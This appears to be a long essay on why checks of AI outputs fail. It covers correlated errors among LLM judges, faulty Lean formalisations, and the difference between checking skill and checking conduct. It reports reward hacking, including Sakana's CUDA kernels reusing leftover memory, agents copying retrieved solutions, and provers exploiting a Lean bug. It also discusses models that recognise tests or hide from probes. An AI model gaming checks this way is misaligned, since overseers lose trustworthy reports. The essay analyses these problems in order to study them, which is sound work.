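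Suppose a test suite accepts every right program and one in a thousand wrong ones. On a hard task, a model makes 10,000 attempts, of which 10 are right. About 10 of the 9,990 wrong programs will also pass, so about half of the rewarded programs are wrong even though the suite makes few mistakes. Physicists looking for rare particles have the same problem with false alarms. But a false alarm in a particle detector doesn't make the next one more likely, while rewarding a wrong program can, because training makes later attempts resemble the rewarded ones. If the 10 wrong programs share a trick, later attempts may use it more often, raising the share of wrong programs that pass above one in a thousand.

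This makes Collins's objection to calibration stronger for reward code than it was for physics. Franklin could say that in physics a substitute signal usually resembles the real one closely enough. A designer calibrates a test suite mostly with programs that contain ordinary mistakes, but a trained policy may produce wrong programs of a kind nobody thought to include.

In science, people carry out a search of this sort. Barnett went back to his experiments when his values disagreed with Einstein's, and according to Feynman's story others stopped checking once they agreed with Millikan. In both cases the selection favoured results that people expected. OPERA's result got intense scrutiny because it contradicted a well-supported theory. Developers hope to see reward rise, and they rarely have a theory precise enough to show that it has risen too far, so a false rise may attract much less suspicion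 than OPERA's result did.

Reward designers have some advantages over physicists. They can read the checker's code, run it again on the same program, and plant an error to see whether the checker detects it. They can also repeat the calibration during training, using outputs from the current model instead of old mistakes. But someone must first use another method to determine which of those outputs are right. DuMond regarded consistency between different measurements as the only test of whether physics is on the right track. Jean Perrin had argued for the existence of atoms in a similar way.

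## Why a false picture of the world fails some independent measurement

When Perrin began his experiments, scientists still disagreed about whether matter is continuous or consists of separate particles. In his Nobel lecture, on the Nobel Prize's *Jean Baptiste Perrin* page, he traced both ideas to ancient philosophers, who were guessing about things too small for the senses to distinguish. Nobody could see a molecule, but if molecules exist, a standard quantity of a substance, such as 18 grams of water, should contain a definite number of them. Perrin therefore measured that number, which is called Avogadro's number.

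Some of Jean Perrin's methods for estimating Avogadro's number used Brownian movement, the constant random motion of tiny particles suspended in a liquid. He measured how the particles thin out with height, how far they move and how fast they rotate. He also collected estimates based on quite different phenomena, such as the viscosity of gases, the blue of the sky and radioactivity. In 1913 he listed thirteen methods, with results between about 6.0 and 7.5 × 10²³. The modern value is 6.02 × 10²³.

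Any of these methods could have been wrong. The results from Brownian movement were all somewhat too high, perhaps because they shared an error, but a mistake about suspended particles would not affect an estimate based on the colour of the sky. If there were no molecules, the rough agreement would be a coincidence. If each method were independently and equally likely to give a result in any of ten orders of magnitude, the chance of twelve methods all matching the thirteenth would be one in a trillion.

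### Where blind spots overlap

In 1981 the philosopher William Wimsatt called a result "robust" if several independent methods all arrive at it. He quoted the biologist Richard Levins: "Our truth is the intersection of independent lies."

To make this more exact, let $B_i$ be the blind spot of instrument $i$, meaning all the mistakes it fails to register. A false model of the world can satisfy that instrument as long as every mistake in the model lies in $B_i$. To satisfy $k$ instruments, every mistake has to lie in

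$$B_1 \cap B_2 \cap \dots \cap B_k$$

Instruments' blind spots usually overlap very little when they have different causes. A false model can still agree with every instrument, but only if it predicts almost everything that the true model predicts about what they measure. It can be wrong about other things. For example, a model of molecules could agree with thirteen ways of counting them and still be wrong about what they look like.

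Philosophers disagree about how much Perrin's results prove. According to *Scientific Realism vs. Anti-Realism* (2024), Penelope Maddy, Alan Chalmers and Robert Hudson find the evidence for atoms strong, while Bas van Fraassen does not. In *The perils of Perrin, in the hands of philosophers* (2008), van Fraassen argues that the usual story distorts what Perrin did and why it mattered. Much of this dispute is about whether successful predictions justify belief in things nobody can observe. The claim about blind spots is more modest because it concerns only whether the predictions are right.

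### The arithmetic of shared errors

Suppose each check misses a certain error with probability $m$, independently of the others, except that with probability $c$ the error falls in a blind spot they all share. The chance that all $k$ checks miss it is

$$c + (1-c)\,m^k$$

If five independent checks each miss an error 20% of the time, all five miss it only 0.032% of the time. If there is also a 10% chance that they share a blind spot, all five miss it about 10% of the time. Adding five more checks would cut the first figure to about one in ten million but leave the second at about 10%. Improving the individual checks wouldn't help much either, because nearly all the remaining risk comes from the shared blind spot.

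Wimsatt described how biologists were misled by assumptions their models shared. They had built twelve mathematical models of group selection, in which natural selection acts on whole groups as well as on individuals. Almost all the models implied that group selection should rarely matter. Michael Wade then tested it on flour beetles and found that it could overwhelm individual selection acting in the opposite direction. When he went back to the models, he found five unrealistic assumptions that each made group selection look weaker. Every model made at least three of them.

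*Derivational Robustness and Independence* points out that a result can survive many changes to a model and still be false if all the versions share a false component. We therefore need to know which differences between checks are useful. Harris (2025), in *Robustness Reexamined*, discusses Jonah Schupbach's proposal that a new check adds support when it can rule out a rival explanation of the earlier results, and argues that the proposal has limits when the checks are theoretical models. The proposal works well for Brownian movement, though. One early explanation was that the moving particles were alive, and *Jean Perrin (1870-1942)* credits the naturalist Robert Brown with proving that they were not. Watching particles of rock could rule out that explanation in a way that watching more pollen under more microscopes could not.

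### Nine judges and two votes

Developers often ask several language models to judge the same output, hoping that one will notice what another misses. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) estimates that nine leading judges provide only about two independent votes, a figure Gupta and Joshi cite in their survey. The nine models, from seven companies, read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer.

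The number of effective votes among $k$ judges is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar\phi}$$

where $\bar\phi$ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. The nine judges had an average correlation of 0.391, which gives 2.18 effective votes. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would provide only about 2.6.

All nine judges were wrong on 51 pairs, but if they were independent, we would expect this on less than one pair. They all agreed on 319 pairs and were wrong on about 9% of those, compared with an expected 0.02% for independent judges. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, barely better than the best single judge at 71.8%.

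Some of these sentence pairs are ambiguous, but that doesn't explain most of the overlap in the judges' errors. Nine judges who share a reasonable minority reading would all count as wrong, yet the judges still provided only 2.67 effective votes on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people agreed. Using judges from different companies didn't solve the problem, since the most strongly correlated pair of judges was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike.

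Newer judges are more accurate but can share even more of their mistakes. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), Hossain, Yousefi and Lim asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to choose the better of two responses in 400 cases. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so their three votes counted for only 1.41 independent votes. All three made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

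Adding weaker judges can make a panel's errors more independent. When Hossain and colleagues combined six leading models with five smaller open ones, the number of effective votes rose from 1.88 to 3.83, because the two groups made mostly different mistakes. But the combined panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, slightly below the 93.3% that GPT, Claude and Grok achieved on their own. Effective votes measure how much random error a panel averages out, which is only one part of accuracy.

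### Tests written by the model that wrote the code

Although the computer runs the program, a unit test may be no more independent than a second opinion, because someone has to decide what output to expect. In the letter-removal task, a model that misreads "remove the first and last occurrence" as "remove every occurrence" will write a program that turns "hellolloll" into "heoo". If it also writes the tests, it may list "heoo" as the expected output. The wrong program then passes and a correct one fails, and a hundred more tests from the same model will mostly repeat the misreading.

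The defective repair tests described earlier show that models often write bad tests, but they don't show how often a model's tests contain the same mistakes as its own code. Gupta and Joshi's survey includes a related result for a verifier that had no reference answer. As the model producing the answers became stronger, the verifier went from rejecting 68% of wrong answers to rejecting 17%. Stronger models seem to make mistakes that are harder to recognise without outside information.

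Tests from another source are more useful. A person might supply the expected outputs, or a program might check a property that any correct answer must have. For this task, the output should be exactly two characters shorter than the input whenever the letter occurs at least twice. That check would catch "heoo", which is six characters shorter, without anyone working out the right answer.

### What an adaptable agent must know

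So far the argument has been about checks that people choose. Two mathematical results lead to a related conclusion about any agent that performs well in enough different situations, however it was built or trained.

In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) describe the environment as a network of variables that influence one another probabilistically. The agent sees some of these variables, makes one decision and receives a utility. Its regret, $\delta$, is how much less utility it gets on average than the best possible agent. Someone then changes the environment, for instance by fixing a variable's value, and tells the agent what has changed. The agent has to do well after every such change, and after random mixtures of changes, without further training.

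They make two main assumptions:

- The decision doesn't affect the environment variables that determine the utility.
- The best decision depends on how the environment behaves, so that no single decision rule is always best.

"Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models" proves that, for almost all decision problems of the kind it studies, the choices of an agent with zero regret determine the whole network of causes behind the utility, including variables the agent can't see. The exceptions require finely tuned probabilities. If regret is at most a small amount $\delta$, the choices determine an approximate network, with an error that grows in proportion to $\delta$.

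Choices can reveal probabilities. Suppose a doctor should treat a patient if the chance of a disease is above one half, and 20% of patients normally have it. The doctor then moves to a ward where a known fraction $q$ of patients, chosen at random, have been deliberately infected in an experiment. The chance that a patient is ill becomes $q + 0.2(1-q)$, which reaches one half when $q$ is 0.375. An observer who sees the doctor start treating patients at that point can work backwards to the original 20%. A doctor who believed the figure was 10% would switch at about 0.444, and would wrongly withhold treatment when $q$ was between the two values.

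Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, vary the agent's goals instead of its environment. The agent moves among a finite set of states, all of which it can observe and reach from any other. The probability $P$ that an action leads from one state to another never changes. A goal can be a sequence of up to $n$ steps, or a choice between such sequences. For every goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance. Its choices then determine an estimate $\hat P$ of each probability, with

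$$|\hat P - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

In the proof, the agent chooses between aiming for an action to succeed at most $k$ times in $n$ attempts and aiming for it to succeed more often than that. The value of $k$ at which the agent changes its choice gives an estimate of how likely the action is to succeed. If the true probability is 50% and $\delta$ is 0.05, the error in this estimate is at most 24 percentage points for goals of 10 steps, 7.3 for 100 steps and 2.3 for 1,000 steps. An agent that only plans one step ahead may not need a model at all.

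In this setting, the many goals work like Perrin's many methods. An agent with a wrong probability might do well on one bet, but there is another it will lose.

### What the theorems leave out

Both results show that the agent's choices contain enough information to reconstruct a model, but not that the agent uses such a model to plan. Later work relaxes some of the conditions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the second result to agents that act partly at random or can't see everything. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) requires good performance only on average over a set of goals.

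The formula is less informative for rare events. If an event has a true probability of one in a thousand, the formula still allows an error of about 0.46 percentage points at $n = 100$ and $\delta = 0.05$. An agent could therefore treat the event as impossible, or as more than five times as likely as it is, and still meet the conditions.

The theorems also define success by what actually happens, whereas a coding model in training succeeds if its program passes the tests. If the tests are wrong, the same reasoning would show at most that the model has learned what passes them.

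Neither theorem shows that the agent's values are good. The 2025 theorem requires the agent to be able to pursue whichever goal someone gives it. The 2024 theorem assumes the utility is known. Richens and Everitt prove that an accurate causal model is enough to find good decisions for any utility that depends on the variables in the model, so the same knowledge would serve a good aim or a bad one.

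### Rival theories and untested places

Different theories can fit all the evidence, which is an old objection to arguments of this kind. Suppose a warning light comes on at the same moment that a pump stops. The light's circuit might stop the pump, or the stopping pump might switch on the light. If a robot can't affect one without the other, either theory will let it reach every goal equally well. Richens and colleagues point out that an agent can perform well on many goals without knowing which of two simultaneous changes caused the other. It does need to know this to adapt to changes in the environment. Once a technician removes the bulb, the two theories make different predictions about the pump.

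Nayebi makes the similar point that different hidden processes can give an agent the same observations on every goal up to a certain length. The objection is therefore correct, but it does little to weaken the claim about skill. If two theories make the same predictions for everything anyone measures, a system that believes the wrong one will do just as well on those measurements. It could fail in new conditions, where the two theories may make different predictions.

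A learner needs to be accurate only where something tests it. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove that an imperfect agent that looks only at its goal and current state must do arbitrarily badly on some sufficiently long goal, so no such agent can meet the 2025 theorem's condition for goals of every length. They instead certify one piece of the agent's knowledge at a time. For a transition with a true probability of 50%, success within 5% of the best possible on suitable goals of up to 100 steps limits the agent's error about that probability to about 1.9 percentage points. The bound doesn't cover other transitions, and an agent can succeed while having a completely wrong model of parts of the world that its tasks never involve.

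Reality reliably corrects a learner's beliefs only where the learner's tasks depend on those beliefs and the errors in its measurements don't all have the same cause. For example, a web agent may need to know exactly how a checkout form works but nothing about how the shop handles refunds. It can complete thousands of purchases with a false belief about refunds, and the error may go unnoticed until a customer asks for one.

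### Can values be measured independently?

An AI system's values are facts about the system, so different ways of measuring them could in principle agree. Whether those values are good is a separate question, which measurement can help answer only by comparing them with a standard that people supply.

The most obvious evidence of a system's goal is its behaviour. Richens and colleagues describe their theorem as one side of a triangle. A planner works out behaviour from a goal and a model of the world, their method recovers the model from behaviour and goals, and inverse reinforcement learning recovers the goal from behaviour and a model. But one environment is usually not enough to identify the goal. If a game always puts a coin on the right, a system that runs to the right looks the same as one that aims for the coin until someone moves it. Researchers therefore need to watch the system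 in several environments, and even then, a system that recognises when people are testing it could behave well in all of them.

Inspecting a model's internal activity could catch such a system, because a probe doesn't depend on the model's behaviour. The experiments on hidden knowledge described earlier give some reason to think this could work. But researchers usually need labelled examples to train or check a probe, and if the labels come from the people who scored the model's behaviour, the probe can reproduce their mistakes. If developers also train the model to satisfy the probe, they may teach it to hide what the probe is meant to detect.

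Long-run outcomes are a third kind of evidence. Advice that sounded kind may leave someone worse off a year later, even though it passed both the rater's review and the probe. However, outcomes arrive late and have many causes besides the system's values. A system with bad values may also produce good outcomes as long as it has no better way to serve its own interests. If it controls the records of those outcomes, it could falsify them, as in the corrupted reward channels discussed earlier.

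These methods have partly different errors, so using all three is better than using one. If each missed a bad value 20% of the time and their errors were independent, all three would miss it in 0.8% of cases. If there were also a 10% chance of a blind spot shared by all three, that figure would rise to 10.7%. Such a blind spot has at least two likely sources. The system may respond to being measured, which molecules don't do, and the same developers may decide what counts as good behaviour, a good probe result and a good outcome.

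Schupbach's proposal suggests a way to reduce the problem. If a model never cheats in tests, it may care about honesty, recognise the tests or expect a penalty. More tests of the same kind can't distinguish between these explanations. Researchers can check whether the model recognises the tests by looking for signs of this inside it, and whether it expects a penalty by watching what it does after it has learned that none will follow.

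Neither check would reveal a mistake in the developers' idea of what honesty requires. To find one, they need other people, whose judgements seem more independent than those of language models. Kohli estimated that ten people judging the sentence pairs would provide between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 for the nine models. But people who share a culture may also share its moral mistakes. In a society where nearly everyone accepted slavery, asking more people would not have shown that slavery was wrong.

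## Where checking an answer is easier than producing it

Independent checks help only if people have the resources to make them. For some tasks they are easy, because checking an answer takes much less work than producing one.

Factoring is the usual example. To find the prime factors of 8,051 by trial division, a person divides by 2, 3, 5, 7 and so on, failing 22 times before 83 divides it exactly, giving 97. To check the answer, they multiply 83 by 97 once. Adding two digits to the number makes the largest factor they may have to try about ten times bigger, but the multiplication takes only slightly longer. Even with better ways of factoring, the gap is enormous for numbers with many hundreds of digits. Cook (2024) points out in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* that the security of the internet depends on gaps like this, where someone can check a solution in a split second but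 has practically no chance of finding it.

### What the class NP implies

NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has evidence that a computer can check quickly. "Quickly" means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. For example, "Does 8,051 have a factor between 2 and 90?" belongs to NP, and 83 is evidence that the answer is "yes."

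The class P contains the questions that a computer can answer quickly without being given any evidence. Every question in P is also in NP, so some questions in NP are easy. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP differ, meaning that some answers can be checked quickly but not found quickly. Even a proof of this would not show that factoring is hard. The definition of NP also doesn't require that a "no" answer have evidence that can be checked quickly.

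The gap between checking an answer and finding one can also shrink when somebody finds a better method. For example, one problem is to decide whether a logical formula with $n$ true-or-false variables can be made true by any setting of them. Checking one setting takes a single pass through the formula, but there are $2^n$ settings to try. According to the exponential time hypothesis, the time needed to solve a standard version of this problem must grow exponentially with $n$ in the worst case. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, published in October 2026, announced a proof that the hypothesis is false. This doesn't settle whether P equals NP, because the time could still grow like $2^{\sqrt{n}}$, which is slower than the hypothesis required but faster than any fixed power of $n$.

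### Wei's law and Wentworth's objection

The gap matters for AI because training needs a way to score attempts. Jason Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* (2025) proposes that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. Wei, an AI researcher, predicts that AI will solve every task that is possible to solve and easy to verify. He gives five conditions for a task to count as verifiable:

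- people agree about which solutions are good;
- checking a solution takes seconds;
- a computer can check many solutions at once;
- the result of the check closely follows the quality of the solution;
- the check can rank solutions and not merely pass or fail them.

In a post that Willison (2025) quotes, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy similarly called verifiability the feature that best predicts what AI will learn to do.

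Wei's main evidence is that most AI benchmarks are easy to verify and that models have solved most of them. But he also notes that it would be hard for a benchmark to become popular if it failed the first four conditions. That leaves few hard-to-check tasks for comparison. Language models also learned a good deal about writing letters and essays by predicting recorded text, without a program to score them. The law is more convincing as a claim about reinforcement learning than about everything AI can learn.

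John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, objects to the more general idea that verification is easier than generation. He thinks the idea comes from looking at problems in NP, a class defined by having solutions that are easy to check. His counterexample is the task of writing a program that halts, meaning that it eventually stops running. Writing one is easy, but no method can determine for every possible program whether it halts.

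Wei and Wentworth disagree less than it seems. Wei lists tasks that take longer to check than to do, such as writing an essay full of factual claims. His law also depends on how easy checking is in absolute terms, whereas Wentworth compares checking with producing. Adding two 900-digit numbers by hand takes about as long as checking the sum by hand, but a computer can score millions of such sums, so the task suits training. Someone delegating work to an AI system cares more about the comparison, because delegation saves little time if checking the work takes as long as doing it.

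One reply to Wentworth is that people can refuse work they can't check. If they ask for a program that halts and receive one they can't understand, they can reject it and ask for a simpler program or a proof. For example, someone can easily multiply two large primes, but a stranger who sees only the product will find it hard to confirm that it has exactly two prime factors. If the producer also hands over the primes, the stranger can confirm it quickly.

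The reply works less well against a producer that is trying to deceive, or that training has selected for getting past the check. Such a producer can supply a program that looks simple but contains a subtle fault. People can ask someone else to look for faults, since a fault is usually easy to confirm once someone has pointed it out. But confirming the faults that were found doesn't show that there are no others.

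### Five kinds of work

How easy a claim is to check therefore depends largely on whether a single example can settle it. The table gives an easy-to-check claim and a hard-to-check one from each of five fields.

| Field | Easier to check | Harder to check |
|---|---|---|
| Code | This input makes the program crash | The program does what its users want on every input |
| Mathematics | These two numbers multiply to give this one | This long proof in ordinary prose has no gap |
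| Experimental science | This molecule binds to that protein | This diet improves the health of most people |
| Security | This attack gets into the system | No attack gets into the system |
| Advice | The train leaves at nine | Changing careers will leave this person better off |

Wei uses code as an example of something much easier to check than to write. A team needs years to write the software behind a website like Instagram, but any layperson can quickly see whether the site works. However, the layperson can see only that a photograph uploads, not whether the site exposes passwords. A thorough test suite can make checking fast, but somebody has to write it first, and earlier sections described how often test suites accept wrong programs.

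An AI system that reports a specific security flaw is much easier to supervise than one that declares software safe, because someone can test the reported flaw by running the attack. Engineers sometimes avoid the harder check by restricting what they accept. For example, many websites let users format their posts with a few simple symbols instead of raw HTML, the code web pages are written in, because checking arbitrary HTML for harmful instructions is difficult.

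Some checks in experimental science take little time and few resources, while others take a lot. Wei's example of the second kind is the diet "Eat only bison and broccoli", which takes a moment to propose and years to test. *9 kinds of hard to verify tasks* argues that hard-to-verify tasks have too little in common to form one category. A reader who commented on it expects AI to automate tasks that are hard to verify only because of the time and resources needed much sooner than the rest. Testing a diet is one of these tasks, since researchers already know how to run the trial.

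Advice with delayed results fails several of Wei's conditions. A thousand machines that each take one second to check an answer can check about 86 million answers a day, but if the result takes five years to appear, developers get one round of results in five years, however many people take part. The result is also noisy, because nobody sees how a person's life would have gone without the advice. If some advice raised the share of people who do well from 50% to 55%, researchers would need about 1,600 people in each of two randomly chosen groups to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. They would then know the average effect, but not whether the advice was good for any particular person.

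### What proof checkers make possible

Research mathematics written in ordinary prose can be hard to check. When OpenAI published its attempts at ten research problems in February 2026, it warned in *Our First Proof submissions* that their correctness was hard to establish without expert review.

Formal proof removes most of that difficulty. A mathematician or a model writes the statement and the proof in a precise language such as Lean, and a small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the rules. The result doesn't depend on how confidently the proof is written, and a thousand-page proof requires no more trust than a one-page proof.

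OpenAI's proof of the local smoothing conjecture shows how quickly a proof can be checked. Christopher Sogge proposed in 1991, roughly, that a wave can focus extremely sharply only for a short time, so at a typical moment it is focused much less sharply. A model produced the proof on 18 October 2026, and OpenAI had a formal version in Lean the next day, according to the Chinese-language news report *OpenAI Announces Three Major Scientific Breakthroughs* (Yang, 2026). Human mathematicians had proved the two-dimensional case in 2019. The new proof covers every dimension and also settles two other central conjectures, Kakeya and Stein's restriction conjecture.

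Checking a proof this way doesn't make anyone understand it. OpenAI described its manuscripts as "a form of raw research data" and asked outside experts to organise groups to study them. Another OpenAI proof went beyond the mathematician Henry Yuen's 2016 theorem. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen presumes the proof is correct because it reportedly has a Lean version, but says he will need time to digest it.

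The kernel also can't determine whether the formal statement says what people meant. On 6 October, OpenAI released results on 372 problems. Four days later, *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reported that 42% had complete Lean certificates, but that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. Confirming this is usually much less work than checking the proofs, since a reader needs to study only the statement and the definitions it uses, but that reader must understand the problem.

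### Proofs of the wrong statement

Formal statements are often faulty. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) audited five collections of Lean problems used to test AI provers. Automatic checks raised 4,833 findings across 13 versions of the collections, which contain about 10,300 problems in all. Many of these versions are copies of one another, and most findings are only warnings that a person has to examine, so the total is not a count of separate errors. The software certified a definite fault for 398 findings, half of them from one collection in which statements had been declared as axioms, which Lean accepts without proof.

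Some faults come from Lean's own conventions. Functions in Lean must always return a value, so Lean defines 2 divided by 0 as 0. For natural numbers, which can't be negative, it defines 2 − 3 as 0. As a result, the statement "$(a-b)+b=a$" is false for natural numbers in Lean, even though it looks obviously true. If $a$ is 2 and $b$ is 3, the left side is 0 + 3, which is 3, not 2.

Other faults make a problem too easy. One formal version required a proof of an inequality but left out the second half of the problem, determining when the two sides are equal. Another had contradictory assumptions, from which anything can be proved, so a prover could "solve" it without learning anything about its subject.

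Faulty problem statements can raise or lower provers' scores. Ammanamanchi and colleagues tested two provers on 20 problems with certified faults that made them impossible to prove, and neither solved any. After the researchers corrected the statements, one prover solved three and the other solved two. In another collection, correcting statements that were too weak lowered success rates.

A search system can expose such a fault before any person notices it. Boris Alexeev used Aristotle, a prover built by the AI company Harmonic, on formal versions of problems by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The formal version of Problem 124 was weaker than the problem Erdős intended, and people noticed only after Aristotle had found a trivial proof. Aristotle could have found this proof without looking for a loophole, since it proved exactly the statement it received.

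Provers have also benefited from errors in the software around the kernel. In Lean versions before 4.20.0, one command could report success even when no proof had passed the kernel's ordinary check. At least three published "proofs" by DeepSeek-Prover-V2 depended on this bug. Ammanamanchi and colleagues conclude that provers trained by reinforcement learning will exploit any loophole that raises their reward. Three proofs are too few to establish that, but they show that a bug outside the kernel can affect published results.

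Numerical checkers must allow for rounding, which gives them a weakness that exact proofs don't have. Wei describes a problem given to AlphaEvolve, a Google system that searches for programs and mathematical constructions. The task is to find the smallest outer hexagon that can hold 11 hexagons with sides of length 1. If the checker ignored overlaps smaller than 0.001, a search could make neighbouring hexagons overlap by slightly less than that and report an outer hexagon smaller than any real arrangement allows. Rechecking the best arrangement with exact arithmetic would expose the overlaps. Similarly, the models that Egashira and colleagues trained on sums learned to give approximate answers within the 10% margin that their checker allowed.

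A training signal can still be useful when the translation into Lean is imperfect. Gupta and Joshi describe a system that takes a model's most common answer to a question, translates it into Lean and tries to prove it. Of the answers it accepted, 84.5% were right. In one comparison, models trained on its verdicts averaged 35.40 across nine benchmarks, while models trained with the true answers averaged 35.56.

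### Why the gap can narrow

A fixed proof checker applies the same standard to strong and weak provers, apart from any bugs. But checkers that rely on judgement can get worse as the model they check gets better.

In *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025), the study mentioned earlier, a verifier missed more mistakes as the model it checked got stronger. The researchers used 14 open models and GPT-4o both to solve problems and to judge solutions without an answer key. That verifier, Qwen2.5-72B, caught 68% of the wrong mathematics solutions from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B. The researchers compared the models on problems that all of them sometimes got wrong, so the difference isn't merely due to stronger models failing on different problems. Weak models often contradict themselves, whereas strong models tend to make one early mistake,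 such as overlooking a case, and then reason consistently from it.

Even if the verifier accepted every right answer, its J for the stronger model would be only 0.17. The lower detection rate can also cancel much of the benefit of a better model. Suppose the weaker model is wrong 60% of the time and the stronger one 20%. With these detection rates, wrong answers that pass the verifier make up about 19% of the weaker model's output and 17% of the stronger model's, even though the stronger model makes only a third as many mistakes.

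The verifiers often checked a solution by solving the problem again and comparing the results, which gives up the advantage of checking. According to Gupta and Joshi, they rejected 49.0% of correct solutions to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% for the easiest quarter. Zhou and colleagues found mistakes in the verifier's own solution in 39.1% of the wrongful rejections on hard problems. Better verifiers helped a lot on medium-difficulty problems but not much on the hardest. The models were mostly small and newer ones have overtaken them, so the exact rates may not hold today.

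Zhang cites two other results that fit this pattern. One is a proof that a judge no more accurate than the model it evaluates can at best halve the number of correct labels needed for the evaluation. The other is an estimate by Zhao and colleagues that the gap between coding agents' scores on visible and held-out tests widens by 28 percentage points for each tenfold increase in program size.

*The Verification Horizon* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen team, argues that coding agents can now generate complex programs easily and that checking those programs reliably has become the harder job. One difficulty is that people often can't fully say what they want until they see a program that gets it wrong. Some of the tasks the team examined referred to private discussions that the agent couldn't read. Others had tests that required the program to reproduce a spelling mistake.

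The team wants a verifier that is practical to use at training scale, reflects what people want and is hard to game. It thinks most existing methods meet only two of these requirements. Tests are easy to run at scale and fairly hard to game, but they cover little of what people want. Expert review reflects what people want and is hard to game, but it is too expensive to use at scale. The team concludes that no fixed reward stays effective as models improve, so developers have to keep rebuilding the verifier.

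That conclusion is too broad for tasks like factoring, where multiplication is a perfect check no matter how capable the model becomes. It is more plausible for ordinary software. The team's own results show that rebuilding can work. The team filtered out poor tasks and monitored how agents reached their solutions. Across three versions of SWE-bench, the share of tasks that agents passed by cheating fell from 28.57% to 0.56%, while the share they passed honestly rose from 40.22% to 60.53%. However, if the monitor missed a new kind of cheating, the honest share could include those passes.

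### Where conduct falls

Some of an agent's conduct is easy to check. Anyone who sees an agent delete another team's file or download the published solution to its task can recognise the act. A test of the finished program misses such acts because it checks only the result. In the Qwen team's training data, 72% of attempts in which the agent had retrieved a solution passed their tests, compared with about 60% of all attempts. Only a record of the agent's steps could separate the attempts that used retrieved solutions from honest ones.

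Such a record makes a bad action easy to confirm, but someone still has to find it among possibly thousands of commands. To confirm that an agent did nothing wrong, someone has to check the whole record, and the record must be complete.

Motives are harder to check because different motives can lead to the same act. An agent that searches the web for an error message may be looking for documentation, as an engineer would, or for a solution to copy. A motive matters largely because it affects what the agent would do in other situations, so a claim that the agent is honest covers far more cases than anyone can observe. Even a thousand truthful answers can't prove that claim, though one deliberate lie can refute it. Honesty therefore resembles Wentworth's halting program, since a truthful answer can be easy to produce while honesty in general is hard to confirm.

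Checking conduct by its delayed effects raises the same problems as checking career advice. People may also disagree about whether the outcome was good even after seeing it, which violates Wei's first condition.

Developers can sometimes avoid these questions by restricting what an agent can do, much as websites restrict HTML. If the test files are read-only, developers don't have to work out whether the agent would have edited them. They can't restrict advice in the same way, because a helpful answer and a manipulative one may need the same permissions.

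## Why faulty rewards for skill are noticed sooner than faulty rewards for conduct

When developers can neither check nor restrict an agent's conduct, they depend on noticing afterwards that training rewarded the wrong thing. They seem to notice sooner when a faulty reward has damaged a skill than when it has damaged conduct. This is probably because a damaged skill eventually causes a visible failure that leaves someone worse off, such as a program crash or a poor score on a held-out test, while bad conduct often scores well on the same measure that encouraged it. However, the evidence is only a handful of cases, and some of them contradict this pattern.

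### How a fault comes to light

People discover a faulty reward when something unexpected happens. With skills, the surprise often comes from new data. Rogero describes a 2018 study of models meant to recognise pneumonia on chest scans. The models had learned to identify scans from hospitals with higher pneumonia rates, and did much worse on unfamiliar scans.

Physical limits can also expose a fault. Suppose a program has to read 4 gigabytes from a chip's memory. The memory delivers at most 2,000 gigabytes per second, so the program needs at least 2 milliseconds. If the recorded time is 0.1 milliseconds, either the clock is wrong or the program hasn't read all its data.

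Bad conduct may cause no such surprise. A flattering model pleases its users, and the programs it writes still run.

How long a fault goes unnoticed depends on how common it is and how easily people recognise it. If a model handles $n$ requests a day, and each has a probability $h$ of leading someone to recognise the fault, the average wait is $1/(nh)$ days. Suppose a model handles 10,000 requests a day and a skill fault causes a crash in one request out of 1,000. If one crash in ten leads someone to recognise the fault, the average wait is one day. If a conduct fault affects one request in ten, but only one affected user in a million recognises it, the average wait is 1,000 days, even though the conduct fault is a hundred times more common.

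### Sakana's speed-ups

In February 2025 the Japanese startup Sakana AI announced a system that wrote CUDA kernels, small programs that run on NVIDIA's graphics chips. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* reports the company's claim that these kernels ran 10 to 100 times faster than the same operations in PyTorch, a standard tool for building AI models.

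Sakana's claim lasted less than a week. According to Kowatek's *Sakana walks back claims that its AI can dramatically speed up model training*, one user on X found that the system's code ran three times slower, and Lucas Beyer of OpenAI pointed to a subtle bug. By 21 February, another critic had posted a complaint, preserved in Scrapbox's *AI CUDA Engineer*, that Sakana had announced the result without basic checks.

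The generated code had reused memory that still held the results of an earlier calculation. If checking software computes the right answer and then releases the memory holding it, a kernel that requests memory may receive that same memory. The kernel can then pass the check in almost no time without writing anything. Sakana said its system could also exploit other weaknesses in the benchmark. The company apologised, made its evaluation harder to game and began revising its results.

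Outsiders found the fault quickly because Sakana made an extraordinary claim about something that anyone with the right chip could measure. A false gain of 5% might have gone unnoticed for much longer. Researchers can look for smaller exploits by scoring the same code on tasks the agent never sees. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* does this for graphics-chip programs written by agents based on three leading models.

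### The goblins

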